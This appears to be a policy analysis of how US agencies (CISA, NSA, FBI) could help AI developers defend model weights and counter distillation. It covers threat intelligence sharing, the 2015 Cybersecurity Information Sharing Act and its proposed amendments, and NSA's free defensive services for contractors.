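A single point of contact has drawbacks too. It would know more about developers than any agency does now, and a developer that fell out with it would have nowhere else to turn. The FBI might still withhold information to protect a criminal case, and NSA might do so to protect a source. The contact would then do little more than connect developers with agencies, although that would still save developers some time.

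CISA is the least threatening candidate because it has little power over companies. In CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, Jessica Maksimov of Americans for Responsible Innovation favors it because it already manages eight critical infrastructure sectors and is used to problems that cut across industries. But CISA depends on other agencies for foreign intelligence. It also lost about a third of its workforce and has only begun to rebuild, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*.

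NSA has the intelligence that developers most need, and the memorandum already gives it a part in the partnerships. But its other roles give developers reason to hesitate before telling it about their security weaknesses. Its director decides which models count as "covered frontier models" under the June order, and the agency wants to use developers' models in its own work, so a developer would be revealing the weak points in its network to an examiner and a customer. NSA also breaks into foreign networks, so it may sometimes want to keep secret a flaw that a developer needs to fix.

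The Commerce Department's center knows the most about AI models and already tests them with developers' agreement. Until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, it is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has no permanent leader, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Two former officials said that the administration had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear political interference, while others think the change could bring more money and attention, but neither would make the center a counterintelligence service.

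CISA seems the best choice as the first point of contact for AI developers, provided that NSA and the FBI send people to work there. Hersman (2026) argues for an "AI threat fusion center" in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, and existing fusion centers bring together staff from different agencies in much this way. The agencies would still have reasons for secrecy, but in a shared office an NSA analyst could at least see that an FBI case and a suspicious server were connected. The office would also need steady leadership, and in late November Sabin (2026) described a vacuum at the top of federal cybersecurity in *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment*.

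### AI as critical infrastructure

Designating AI as a critical infrastructure sector would give developers a lead agency, because each of the 16 sectors the government currently recognizes has one. In *The Invisible Backbone* (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation asks the president to add AI, defined broadly to include developers and their model weights, data centers, specialized chips and the services that deliver models to customers.

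CyberScoop reports that designation gives access to federal services, many of them free. They include help with responding to an attack and keeping operations going, security software, a program that continuously checks networks for weaknesses, and real-time threat intelligence tailored to the recipient. Americans for Responsible Innovation also wants intelligence agencies to assess the risks to the AI sector and share the results with companies where the law allows.

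The group says that designation would also subject the AI sector to the incident-reporting requirements of a 2022 law. It separately proposes that Congress have CISA audit the security of AI data centers and work with companies on enforceable standards. Developers could still turn down the free services, but the full package would give CISA some of the authority whose absence now makes it an unthreatening contact.

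The legal definition of critical infrastructure also fits the theft of weights badly. It covers systems so vital that their "incapacity or destruction" would seriously damage security, the economy or public health. A thief who copies a model's weights does not incapacitate anything, since the developer still has its copy and its customers notice no difference. An agency focused on keeping AI services running could succeed at that and still miss the theft.

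To decide whether a sector qualifies, CISA has proposed asking whether:

- its parts form a coherent whole that serves common functions;
- disrupting it would have debilitating effects;
- existing rules fail to manage its risks;
- it would benefit from the coordination that designation brings.

CISA proposed evaluating space systems and the bioeconomy as possible critical infrastructure sectors, but President Biden added neither when he renewed the list in 2024. Officials said that space was already part of so many sectors that a separate one made no sense, and that the bioeconomy's risks were not distinctive enough. Americans for Responsible Innovation replies that AI has no comparable regulator and faces unusual threats, including the theft of weights. This answers the bioeconomy objection fairly well, but the space objection less well, because the group's own case rests on how deeply AI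 is embedded in other sectors.

Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, expects frontier models to gain critical infrastructure status one day, perhaps within an existing sector such as information technology. He also predicts that agencies will fight over which one would lead.

Developers may not have to wait for the president. In July the Department of Homeland Security launched a program called ANCHOR-CI, which Hayden says allows CISA's director to add individual companies to existing sectors. OpenAI or Anthropic might join one this way before anyone agrees on what the AI sector is. It is less certain how useful membership would be. Bob Kolasky, a former head of CISA's National Risk Management Center, told CyberScoop that the existing sectors are "all over the place in terms of how they're functioning".

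## Threat intelligence: what is shared and what a defender can do with it

Whichever agency becomes developers' first contact, much of what it passes on will be threat intelligence. Security teams sort this information into three types by the decisions it can inform. Strategic intelligence concerns attackers' aims and long-term trends. Operational intelligence describes a particular campaign and its methods. Tactical intelligence consists of details a security team can act on within hours. The table gives an invented example of each.

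| Type | Example for a developer | Who would use it | What they might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | A foreign government has told its intelligence service to obtain American model weights | Executives | Pay for SL4 defenses sooner |
| Operational | The service's hackers phone cloud companies' help desks and ask for password resets | Security managers | Ask suppliers how they check callers' identities |
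| Tactical | The internet address of the server from which the hackers log in | Analysts who monitor the network | Search past logins and block the address |

Tactical intelligence becomes outdated fastest, because an attacker can rent a new server in minutes. Intelligence about attackers' methods stays useful for longer, because hackers need time to learn new ones. Strategic intelligence may stay useful for years, since a government may want model weights for that long, and it would also help a developer decide which security level to aim for.

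Agencies already publish some intelligence that anyone can use. Mitch and colleagues mention an October 2024 report by several agencies on how Iranian hackers were guessing passwords to get into American critical infrastructure, and CISA's catalog of software flaws that attackers are known to exploit, which can help a developer decide what to update first. Neither is specific to AI companies. Warnings about a foreign intelligence service's plans against a particular developer are more likely to start out classified.

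### From an intercept to a detection rule

Suppose the NSA intercepts a message in which a foreign intelligence officer asks which administrators at a cloud company manage an American AI developer's account. He also mentions a server that his colleagues will log in from once they have a password.

NSA has the message immediately, but an analyst still has to translate it and realize that it matters. The officer may have named only the cloud company, and the analyst may not know which AI developers are its customers. If threats to AI developers are a low priority for the agency, this step alone could take weeks.

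NSA would be reluctant to send the developer the message itself, because the foreign service might find out that someone was reading its officers' mail and change how they communicate. The analyst therefore writes a tearline, perhaps warning that a foreign actor could be targeting administrators at cloud providers that serve American AI companies, and giving the server's address.

The tearline leaves out the country, the name of the cloud company, and the officer's interest in one particular developer. The reader also cannot tell whether the warning rests on a single remark or a year of surveillance. More time passes while officials approve the wording and find the right person at the developer to receive the warning.

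The address is the easiest part of the tearline to use. An analyst at the developer searches the company's login records for it. A match would deserve investigation but might be innocent, since attackers often rent servers that other people also use. Finding no match would prove little, because the hackers may not have started yet, may have changed servers, or may have logged in before the company's oldest surviving records begin. They may also have reached only the cloud company's systems, whose records the developer cannot see. The cloud company could run the same search, but the conditions attached to the tearline may forbid the analyst from passing it on.

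The analyst can get more lasting value from the warning by writing a detection rule, which tells the company's monitoring software to raise an alarm when it sees a certain pattern. A rule that looks for the address stops working when the hackers rent another server, so it is better to look for behavior they would find hard to avoid. For example, the software could raise an alarm whenever a cloud administrator logs in from an unfamiliar network and then opens the storage that holds the weights. Honest administrators will sometimes trigger this rule, such as when they travel, so she has to adjust it until the alarms are few enough to investigate.

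A good security team could have written that rule without NSA's help, but the tearline gives the team a reason to write it this week and to take the first alarm seriously.

Mitch and colleagues outline a version of this process in which developers also send information back. A lead agency passes the tearline to developers, and their security teams report what they find, even if they find nothing. The agency combines the answers, removes the companies' names and sends the result to the intelligence agencies, which then give further details to the developers that found a match. In the invented case, a match might persuade NSA to reveal which cloud company the officer had asked about. A developer that reported a match would, however, reveal to the lead agency that it might have an intruder.

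### Clearances or summaries

The alternative to a tearline is to clear some of the developer's staff to read the original report. A cleared employee could have learned that the foreign officer's questions were about her own company, and which supplier they concerned. She could also have questioned the analyst who wrote the report. This matters most for expensive decisions. A developer might search its logs because of a vague warning, but it would want much better evidence before moving its weights away from a cloud company.

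Employees must read such reports in a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), a room built to prevent eavesdropping. Mitch and colleagues note that some companies, such as Google, already handle classified data, while newer developers may have no suitable facilities. Anthropic has asked the government for faster clearances, which would shorten the wait but would not help employees who are foreign nationals.

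A cleared employee may also be unable to use what she has read. She cannot tell uncleared colleagues about it. She also cannot type a classified address into the company's ordinary log search, because that would put the secret on an unclassified network. The government has tried to get around this last problem by having internet providers use the NSA's secret signatures on companies' behalf.

Everyone who needs a tearline can read it, including foreign engineers and, if its terms allow, the supplier. But a tearline leaves out detail, and officials have to spend time deciding what is safe to release. The intelligence agency also takes a risk with every tearline, since even a vague warning can lead a foreign service to a source.

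A developer would do best with both the full report and the tearline. Its security chief could read the full report and tell her colleagues that the tearline deserved their attention, and they could then search the logs without knowing any secrets. They would have to trust her judgment about evidence they could not examine, but that is acceptable for a log search, which wastes little effort if she is wrong.

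### NSA's exchanges and CISA's playbook

NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center exchanges intelligence with selected companies under non-disclosure agreements. NSA's *Collaborative Partnerships* says the agency looks for companies whose defenses protect many others. Its list includes cloud and internet providers, makers of security software, and firms that respond to break-ins. The agency vets applicants.

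A developer can benefit from these exchanges without taking part. In the invented case, NSA could have warned the cloud company directly. The company has the relevant login records and knows who its administrators are, so it could have used the warning better than the developer could. NSA claims that the center and its partners have hardened "billions of endpoints", meaning computers and other devices, but does not explain how it counted them or what attacks this prevented.

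Kristina Walter, then the center's head, told The Washington Times (2024) that it had enlisted more than 1,000 cybersecurity companies and was also forming a smaller number of partnerships with AI companies. NSA would tell these AI companies what it knew about state hackers targeting or misusing AI. She did not name the companies and said the choice depended on which would have the biggest impact on national security. On that basis, a small developer with a valuable model might not be invited.

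Jami Wise, another NSA official, gave an example of such a partnership. NSA knew that hackers were targeting a capability that one of the center's partners offered. It bought one of the devices involved so that its experts could examine it, and at the same time worked with four industry partners to reduce the danger. This is much more useful than sharing a list of addresses, because NSA contributed knowledge of the attackers' target and the companies could make changes that NSA had no power to make.

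Walter said that partners could do what they wanted with the information, that the center's work with companies played no part in American offensive operations, and that foreign states did not attack partners more often because of it. Non-disclosure agreements make these claims difficult to check from outside. The exchange is two-way, so developers also give NSA information. The agreements may limit whom NSA can share it with, but NSA still knows what it has learned.

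CISA runs a more open arrangement through its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative. In January 2025 it published an AI playbook for the collaborative, which about 150 specialists helped shape in two practice exercises hosted by Microsoft and Scale AI. In the playbook, CISA asks members to report incidents and vulnerabilities involving AI systems and explains what it may do with the reports. CISA removes names before it passes anything on, and the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives some legal protection to companies that report.

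For a developer, an intruder on a server holding weights would be an incident to report, and a flaw in the software that loads the weights would be a vulnerability, but it is less clear where a suspicious job applicant would fit. Mitch and colleagues also suggest expanding the playbook to explicitly cover threat information such as indicators. That would be useful because a developer that blocked an attack could then warn others about the attacker's servers even if no incident followed.

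### How good the information has been

Very little public evidence exists about the quality of government intelligence for AI developers. Mitch and colleagues write that interviewees sometimes found government information not actionable or relevant, and were confused by the number of agency contacts. Their study drew on 17 interviews, but for this finding they cite only one, with an industry expert in March 2025, and a Congressional Research Service report from June 2015, before OpenAI existed. The complaint that agencies share too much short-lived technical data comes from the same interview.

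In a 2019 Ponemon Institute survey of companies in North America and the United Kingdom that used threat intelligence, only 15 to 18 percent of respondents called a government program their primary source, and 17 percent named an ISAC or similar body. A secondary source can still be valuable if it contains information that the others lack. A developer can test this by checking how many of the government's indicators are missing from the feeds it already buys. For indicators that appear in both, it can measure how many days earlier or later the government's version arrived.

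More information can make a developer less secure. A security team can investigate only so many alarms in a day, and Mitch and colleagues warn that excess information can cause the team to miss the reports that would have exposed an attack.

There is better evidence about one large program. CISA started Automated Indicator Sharing in 2016 to let agencies and companies exchange indicators in a form that their computers can read and use without human help. The Homeland Security Department's Office of Inspector General (DHS OIG) has audited it repeatedly. The feed grew at first and then collapsed:

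| Years | Participants | Volume of indicators |
|---|---|---|
| 2017–2018 | More than at the launch | Up |
| 2019–2020 | Federal up more than 15 percent, non-federal up 13 percent | Up |
| 2021–2022 | Down from 304 to 135 | Down 93 percent |

The auditors criticized the feed even while it was growing. DHS OIG (2020) recommended that CISA finish upgrading the system, hire staff for training and outreach, and get participants to share more. Two years later, DHS OIG (2022) again found limited progress on quality. Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system* quotes the auditors as saying the information "was not always adequate to identify and mitigate cyber threats".

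Participation fell partly because CISA had no strategy for recruiting and keeping companies, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. The volume of shared indicators fell because one key federal agency stopped sharing them over unspecified security concerns about transferring them to CISA's system, The Washington Times reports. SANS, a security training organization, considers part of the audit's account mistaken. But if this explanation for the fall in volume is right, a feed meant to pool the knowledge of hundreds of participants depended overwhelmingly on one of them.

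The 93 percent drop in shared indicators may not have made companies less safe. If most of the missing indicators were stale, or came with too little explanation to act on, losing them may have done little harm. The audits measured how much CISA shared and what recipients thought of it, but not how many attacks the feed stopped.

Later reviews were more favorable. DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) found that CISA had met the 2015 sharing act's requirements but had no final plan for continuing the feed after the act expired. HSToday's *OIG* adds that CISA had made progress since the previous review, including by classifying its indicators properly. A joint review by the inspectors general of the intelligence community and six departments, which Mondaq summarizes, found sharing under the act adequate, though barriers remained.

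Even an excellent feed of this kind would offer little protection against a state attacker that badly wanted one developer's weights. The attacker could use servers and malware it had never used elsewhere, so other companies would have no traces to share. The feed is more useful against hackers who reuse their tools. The audits reveal little about tailored warnings from NSA or the FBI, which could be much better or much worse than the feed.

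### The September 2026 advisory on distillation

In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI published a warning written specifically for AI developers, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models since at least late 2024, and of extracting billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

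The advisory contains all three types of intelligence. At the strategic level, the agencies judged that distillation was the core of these companies' AI development, and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it. At the operational level, they described how the companies get around American developers' restrictions on users in China. They buy access through a gray market of intermediaries known as "transfer stations", which hide where a request comes from. The companies also spread requests across many premium accounts, and their software automatically switches to another route when a developer blocks one.

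The tactical intelligence is mostly patterns to look for in customers' behavior. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists accounts that run around the clock without the pauses of a human user, new subscriptions that quickly reach their usage limit, and groups of accounts that act together. A developer can turn each pattern into a detection rule.

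The agencies also advised developers on what to do after detecting a campaign. A developer can subtly change its model's answers, show less of the model's reasoning, or quietly move a suspected distiller to a weaker model. These measures make the answers less useful for training a competing model. But the agencies warn that distillers check answer quality to detect such changes. A customer wrongly suspected of distillation would also get worse answers without knowing why.

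Anyone may share the advisory, so cloud companies and small developers can use it without clearances or secure rooms. Distillers can read it too, and one that learns that constant activity exposes its accounts can program them to stop at night.

Developers already knew much of this. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* reports that in early 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft were banning accounts they suspected of distillation, and that OpenAI investigated DeepSeek. By April 2026, when the White House issued its own warning, OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly blamed Chinese companies including DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the government's plan would worry China's AI companies much.

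The agencies could still add something, because each developer sees only the requests made to its own models. Anthropic might know that a group of accounts was distilling Claude without knowing that the same people were also distilling GPT and Gemini. The agencies recommended that developers, cloud platforms and the intermediaries that resell access compare what they see. Developers could start with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit through which they already share information about threats. The agencies also made a judgment about the Chinese government's awareness that developers could hardly have reached from their own logs. The agencies did not say that Beijing had ordered the campaigns.

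Some of the details are hard to reconcile. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after DeepSeek released R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models or combined lists from different periods. This hardly affects the advice on detection, but a developer searching its records for a particular campaign would need the right dates.

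None of this concerns the theft of weights. The distillers broke the developers' terms of use but did not need to enter the network where the weights are stored. A developer could follow all the advice about customer accounts and still miss an intruder copying its weights.

Distillation also leaves evidence in the developer's own records, so the developer has a good chance of discovering it without the government. A foreign intelligence service's plan to bribe an engineer or break into a supplier might leave no trace in those records, and an intelligence agency that learned of the plan would be much less willing to publish its findings.

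## The law that protects voluntary sharing

If a developer compared its records of suspected distillers with a competitor's, as the September advisory recommended, customers could sue it for sharing their data and antitrust authorities could object to the cooperation. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 removes much of this risk, but only for the kinds of information it defines. A renewal in February 2026 changed only the expiry date, according to Fein (2026), a lawyer at Covington. A stopgap now keeps the act in force until December 11.

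### What a company may do

The central provision, *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats* in the U.S. Code, lets a company monitor networks, operate defensive measures on them, and exchange indicators and defensive measures with other companies and the federal government, all for cybersecurity purposes. The company needs the owner's written consent to monitor or operate defensive measures on a network that isn't its own.

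It may do all this "notwithstanding any other provision of law", which overrides privacy statutes that would otherwise restrict it. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) counts 22 states that have passed broad privacy laws since the act took effect. These laws can treat even an internet address as personal data.

A "defensive measure" is any action, device or technique that detects, prevents or reduces a threat to a computer system. The rule that raises an alarm when an administrator logs in from an unfamiliar network would count. The definition excludes measures that break into or substantially harm other people's systems, so a developer that found its stolen weights on a foreign server could not rely on the act to break in and delete them.

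A "cyber threat indicator" is information "necessary to describe or identify" one of the following:

- malicious reconnaissance, such as probing a network for weak points;
- a way of defeating a security control or exploiting a vulnerability;
- a vulnerability itself;
- a way of tricking a legitimate user into helping an attacker "unwittingly";
- the channel through which an attacker controls a compromised machine;
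- the harm an incident has caused or could cause, including what the attacker took;
- "any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat", unless another law forbids disclosing it.

The act defines a cybersecurity threat as an action on or through an information system that may result in an unauthorized effort to harm the system or the information on it. The definition excludes speech that the First Amendment protects and actions that violate only a consumer term of service or a consumer license.

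Before sharing an indicator, a company must check it for personal information, or run software that does so. It must remove any information that it "knows at the time of sharing" to be personal and that is "not directly related to a cybersecurity threat." If the indicator comes from a malicious email, the company can share the sender's address but should usually remove the name of the employee who received it.

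### The protections

How well the act protects a developer depends partly on whom it tells.

| Protection | Report sent through CISA's channel | Report sent straight to NSA or the FBI | Warning sent to another company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissal of lawsuits over the sharing | Yes | Usually not | Yes |
| Antitrust exemption | Not needed | Not needed | Yes |
| Exemption from freedom-of-information requests | Yes | Yes | Not needed |
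| Legal privilege preserved | Yes | Yes | No |
| Limits on regulatory use | Yes | Yes | Only if it reaches a government |

**Liability.** Courts must promptly dismiss a lawsuit against a company for monitoring or sharing that follows the act's rules. The liability clause covers sharing defensive measures but does not mention operating them. However, the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) lists "implementing protective actions" among the activities the clause protects.

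This protection generally covers a company's report to the government only if it goes through the Department of Homeland Security's channel, which CISA runs. Outside that channel, it also covers follow-up conversations about an indicator already shared and reports to the company's own regulator. The act lets the president add a second channel, but not one run by the Defense Department or NSA.

This fits poorly with the June memorandum, which gave NSA a part in the partnerships with developers and left out CISA. A developer that emailed NSA first would keep the other protections but might have to defend a lawsuit. It could avoid this by reporting to CISA before discussing the report with NSA, but its staff would have to remember that order during an emergency.

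**Antitrust.** The law lets companies exchange indicators and help each other deal with a threat without breaking antitrust rules, though they still may not fix prices or divide up markets. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had already said in 2014 that such cooperation was unlikely to be illegal, but the think tank FDD (2026) notes that the agencies made an exception for information that might reveal business details or affect prices.

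Information that a company shares under the act is exempt from federal and state open-records laws. Without this exemption, a journalist, competitor or attacker could obtain a developer's report of an unfixed weakness.

**Legal privilege.** After a break-in, a company's lawyers often commission a confidential investigation, which the company can refuse to show to people who sue it. The company can lose this right, called legal privilege, if it gives the material to outsiders. Under the act, a company that shares indicators with the federal government keeps its legal privilege and trade-secret protection. This clause does not cover sharing with a competitor.

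**Regulatory use.** Federal, state and local governments may not use the shared information to regulate or take enforcement action against a company's lawful activities, but they may use it to inform new cybersecurity rules. For example, if several developers reported thefts through badly protected backups, an agency with the necessary authority could write a rule on protecting backups, but could not use the reports to penalize those developers for lawful practices.

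### What agencies may do

The act requires CISA's automated channel to pass each report it receives to the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy, Justice and the Treasury, and to the director of national intelligence. NSA is part of Defense and the FBI is part of Justice, so a developer that chooses CISA because it is not an intelligence or law enforcement agency should still expect both kinds of agency to see what it sends.

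Agencies may use the information "solely" for listed purposes. One is cybersecurity, including finding out who is behind a threat. Agencies may also use the information to respond to specific threats of death, serious injury or serious economic harm, and to serious threats to children. They may use it to investigate and prosecute crimes arising from those specific threats, as well as fraud, identity theft, hacking, espionage and the theft of trade secrets. A developer whose weights had been stolen would probably welcome its use against the last three.

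The act also contains an anti-tasking clause. The act does not authorize agencies to require a company to provide information, to withhold indicators from a company that shares none of its own, or to make a federal grant or contract depend on sharing indicators. A company faces no liability for choosing not to participate.

These guarantees are narrower than they look. The clause limits only what the act itself permits, so an agency can still demand information under any other legal power it has. The ban on conditions covers indicators but not other kinds of help, so an agency could, for instance, offer staff vetting only to developers that report attacks.

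Sharing an indicator does not create "a right or benefit to similar information" from the government, so a developer could report every intrusion to CISA and receive nothing useful in return.

### Four things a developer might share

The easiest case is the address of a server that an attacker uses to control a compromised machine. The address is plainly an indicator. It may count as personal data under state law, but the developer can leave it in because it is directly related to the threat.

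It is harder to tell whether the act covers sharing a suspicious employee's name. If an engineer has copied confidential files to a private account, that is an action on an information system. His name might be necessary to identify the threat, although the developer could describe the method without it. If the only evidence is that he has been secretly meeting a foreign diplomat, no information system is involved and the act probably does not apply. The category for manipulated users does not cover an employee who takes a bribe, because he is not helping "unwittingly".

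The developer can usually still report him to the FBI, since the act does not limit otherwise lawful disclosures. Warning competitors is riskier because he might sue for defamation, and the act might not get the case dismissed. Davis Wright Tremaine also points out that California's privacy law has only a limited exemption for fighting crime, which covers disclosures to law enforcement.

It is also doubtful whether the law covers a pattern of queries used to copy a model through distillation. The developer could argue that distillers are extracting something it keeps confidential, and that they defeat a security control when they disguise their location to get around the developer's restrictions on users in China. But each query may be one the model is supposed to answer, and the customer may have done nothing worse than break the terms of use.

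Because of the exclusion for consumer terms, queries sent through a business account might qualify as a threat while the same queries sent through personal subscriptions might not. The developer would have a stronger case if the customer used a false identity or stolen payment details, because the customer would no longer be "solely" violating the terms.

Whether the act covers a flaw in the model depends on what the flaw endangers. The act defines a vulnerability as something that could help defeat a security control, and security controls protect information systems and the information on them. A prompt that makes a model reveal another customer's files clearly qualifies. One that makes it explain how to produce a nerve agent probably does not, since no computer system is at risk. A prompt that gets the model to write malware falls between these cases, because the malware endangers other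 people's systems.

The difference could matter a great deal to a developer that wants to be open with the government. Anthropic believes that a reported bypass of Fable 5's safeguards led to the directive against its models. A developer that reported such a bypass could argue under the act that the limits on regulatory use ruled out an order based on that report, but only if the bypass counted as an indicator. It is not publicly known whether anyone shared the Fable 5 bypass under the act.

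Officials have offered little guidance on these questions. CISA's *JCDC AI Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025) tells companies that the act's protections support collaboration on AI cybersecurity, but a court would look at the act's definitions. CNAS's *America's AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (2026) notes that the Department of Homeland Security's guidance, updated in November 2025, does not mention AI. Companies that are unsure what the act covers may not share information.

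### Proposals to cover AI

Michael Daniel, who heads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a threat-sharing group, and co-wrote the CNAS essay, thinks one could make a good argument that the existing definitions cover much of what AI requires. He told Roll Call that he would still add distillation (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). The CNAS essay proposes naming signs of distillation in the definitions, such as unusual query patterns and coordinated extraction. This would be the simplest way to settle whether they cover distillation, which is the most doubtful case.

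*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (Garbarino, 2025) would attach Representative Andrew Garbarino's renewal bill to a defense bill. The renewal bill takes a different approach by adding vulnerabilities affecting AI to the definition of an indicator. That would help with flaws in models, but the text does not mention distillation. The bill would also let agencies give selected people at AI companies one-time access to classified information, which could spare a developer the wait for a full clearance when the threat is urgent.

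The House has since passed a defense bill that would renew the act through 2035 and define AI, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026). In the Senate, Rand Paul has blocked a long renewal because he wants an amendment that would stop officials from pressuring social media companies to restrict speech. That dispute has little to do with AI developers, but it is delaying the changes that would help them.

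Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks want a separate law. *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), from Senator Schiff's office, says that AI threat-sharing has no protection equivalent to the one for cyber threats. This claim is too strong, since a stolen password or a hacked server is a cyber threat whether the victim is a bank or an AI developer. It is closer to the truth for distillation.

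The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, which Senators Schiff and Banks (2026) introduced in July, explicitly covers copying weights and "systematic querying" to replicate a model. Representative Bob Latta had offered similar wording in June in his *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). The Senate bill would let developers exchange information and assistance about these threats. It would also let them agree to delay a model's release if they first notified the Justice Department.

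The bill would deal only with antitrust, however, so it would offer no protection from customers' privacy suits. It would restrict how the government may use a notice of a planned delay, but not how agencies may use threat information from developers. A company accused of breaking antitrust law would have to prove that it acted in good faith and only for security. The bill also would not permit exchanges of price or cost information, and FDD worries that cooperation on distillation could involve data that companies use to set prices.

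It would still be an improvement for developers that want to warn each other quickly. The legal journal Just Security notes that getting advice from the antitrust agencies often takes months. Developers already share some information through the Frontier Model Forum, but its members don't include SpaceXAI or any startups.

### The privacy objection

Critics of the 2015 sharing act have long worried that it lets companies give the government information about their customers without a warrant. Customers cannot sue over sharing that follows the rules. The FBI and intelligence agencies, and any state and local police who receive the information, can use it for purposes other than stopping hackers, including some criminal prosecutions.

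The act addresses privacy concerns by requiring companies to remove irrelevant personal information, requiring agencies to do the same before passing indicators on, and allowing the information to be used only for listed purposes. The Congressional Research Service reports that recent inspector general reviews found no sharing of personal information in violation of the act. CNAS concludes that a decade of practice has done much to resolve the concerns.

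That record is reassuring, but it mostly shows that people have followed the rules, whereas critics complain that the rules allow too much. A company can leave in personal details if it does not know they are personal or if they relate directly to a threat. The permitted uses also go well beyond cybersecurity.

A developer's evidence of distillation might include thousands of prompts in which customers may have discussed their health or their employers' secrets. If the developer suspected those customers of distillation, it could argue that the prompts were directly related to the threat and share them with names attached. A wrongly suspected customer might never find out, partly because open-records laws do not apply to the shared data.

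Developers can avoid most of this by sharing less. Davis Wright Tremaine advises companies to minimize, aggregate and anonymize what they share. The warning signs in the September advisory mostly concern how accounts behave, so a developer could share them without prompts.

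## Free technical services for defense contractors and others

A developer can decide how much to share when it reports an attack, but it has less choice when it signs up for a technical service, because the service needs data from its network to work.

The best-known free services are the four that NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center offers to defense contractors. According to NSA's *DIB Cybersecurity Services* (DIB stands for "defense industrial base"), companies can enroll in one or all of them. The Defense Department pays for them, and commercial suppliers run much of the technology.

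| Service | What the company provides | Attack it could stop | Attack that would get past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protective DNS | A record of the websites and servers its machines look up | Malware that contacts a known malicious server | Malware that contacts a brand-new one |
| Attack surface management | Its internet addresses and domain names | A break-in through an unpatched machine that faces the internet | A login with a stolen password |
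| Autonomous penetration testing | Access to its internal network for the test software | An intruder moving from an office laptop to more valuable systems | An engineer who misuses access he needs for his job |
| Threat intelligence collaboration | Questions and findings from its analysts | A campaign that NSA has already noticed | A campaign that NSA has not noticed |

### The domain-name filter

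When an employee clicks on a link, her computer looks up the website's name in the Domain Name System (DNS) to get its numerical address. A company that uses Protective DNS sends these lookups to a commercial supplier working with NSA. The supplier checks each name against lists of malicious sites from private vendors and NSA, and withholds the address if it finds a match. The link in a phishing email then won't open the site, and malware already on the computer may be unable to reach its operator. One small manufacturer told NSA (2024) that setup took 15 minutes.

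NSA receives the lookup data and searches it for signs of state hackers. In 2024 the service was handling 70 million lookups a day. The lookups show which outside services a company's machines contact and when, though they do not contain emails or model weights. If a developer's executives suddenly started visiting the websites of a chip maker and a law firm that specializes in mergers, NSA might guess that the developer was considering a merger with the chip maker. A developer would therefore want the agreement to limit how long NSA can keep the data and what else it can use it for.

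The filter had blocked four billion lookups by November 2024, according to NSA's *National Security Agency Cybersecurity Services* (2024). NSA's own indicators accounted for just over 140 million, about 3.5 percent. Commercial lists, which a developer can buy, presumably accounted for the rest.

NSA's indicators mattered much more for a group of over 20 companies that supply US forces in Europe. NSA credits the indicators with 3.2 million of the 3.4 million threats it blocked for the group. More state hackers may have targeted these companies, but a few infected machines repeatedly trying the same address could also produce such a figure. Neither count measures how many break-ins the filter prevented.

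Like shared indicators, the filter does little against tailored attacks. An expert quoted in Security Magazine pointed out that these attacks can use domains that don't have a bad reputation yet. An attacker could also send stolen weights to an ordinary cloud storage service that no list would block.

### Scans from outside

Attack surface management starts with an inventory of a company's machines that anyone can reach from the internet. NSA scans these machines for known flaws and produces a report that starts with the flaws attackers are already exploiting. A foreign intelligence service could learn most of what NSA learns from a single scan by running its own. Repeated scans also show how quickly the company fixes its flaws.

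This service addresses a common way for attackers to get in. Bailey Bickley, who leads NSA's work with the defense industrial base, said that Chinese state hackers still like to use publicly known flaws in unpatched machines. This spares them from using up secret flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#BHUSA* (2025).

The most convincing published success involved companies that move cargo and troops for the US military. NSA found that several had known flaws in their software and that hackers were trying to exploit them. It alerted the companies, which patched the flaws within hours and confirmed that nobody had got in. NSA is the only source for this account, but the account describes a specific attack and its outcome, whereas most of the agency's published results are totals.

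### Automated break-ins

A penetration test is a simulated attack. NSA's test uses NodeZero, a program made by Horizon3.ai that looks for ways to take over a network without a human hacker directing each step. The contractor starts the test and can have the program attack from outside or act as a malicious insider, with or without a valid password. The program then uses any passwords and configuration mistakes it finds to reach other machines. After fixing a problem, the contractor can rerun the test to check that the fix works.

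About 200 contractors took part in the first year. The tests found 50,000 vulnerabilities, and the companies fixed about 70 percent of them. At one research company, the program took five minutes to reach over three million files, including sensitive material on nuclear-powered submarines and aircraft carriers. Horizon3.ai told Infosecurity Magazine that its median time to take over a network's central system for managing accounts was 13 minutes. Stealing most of the logins did not require advanced techniques.

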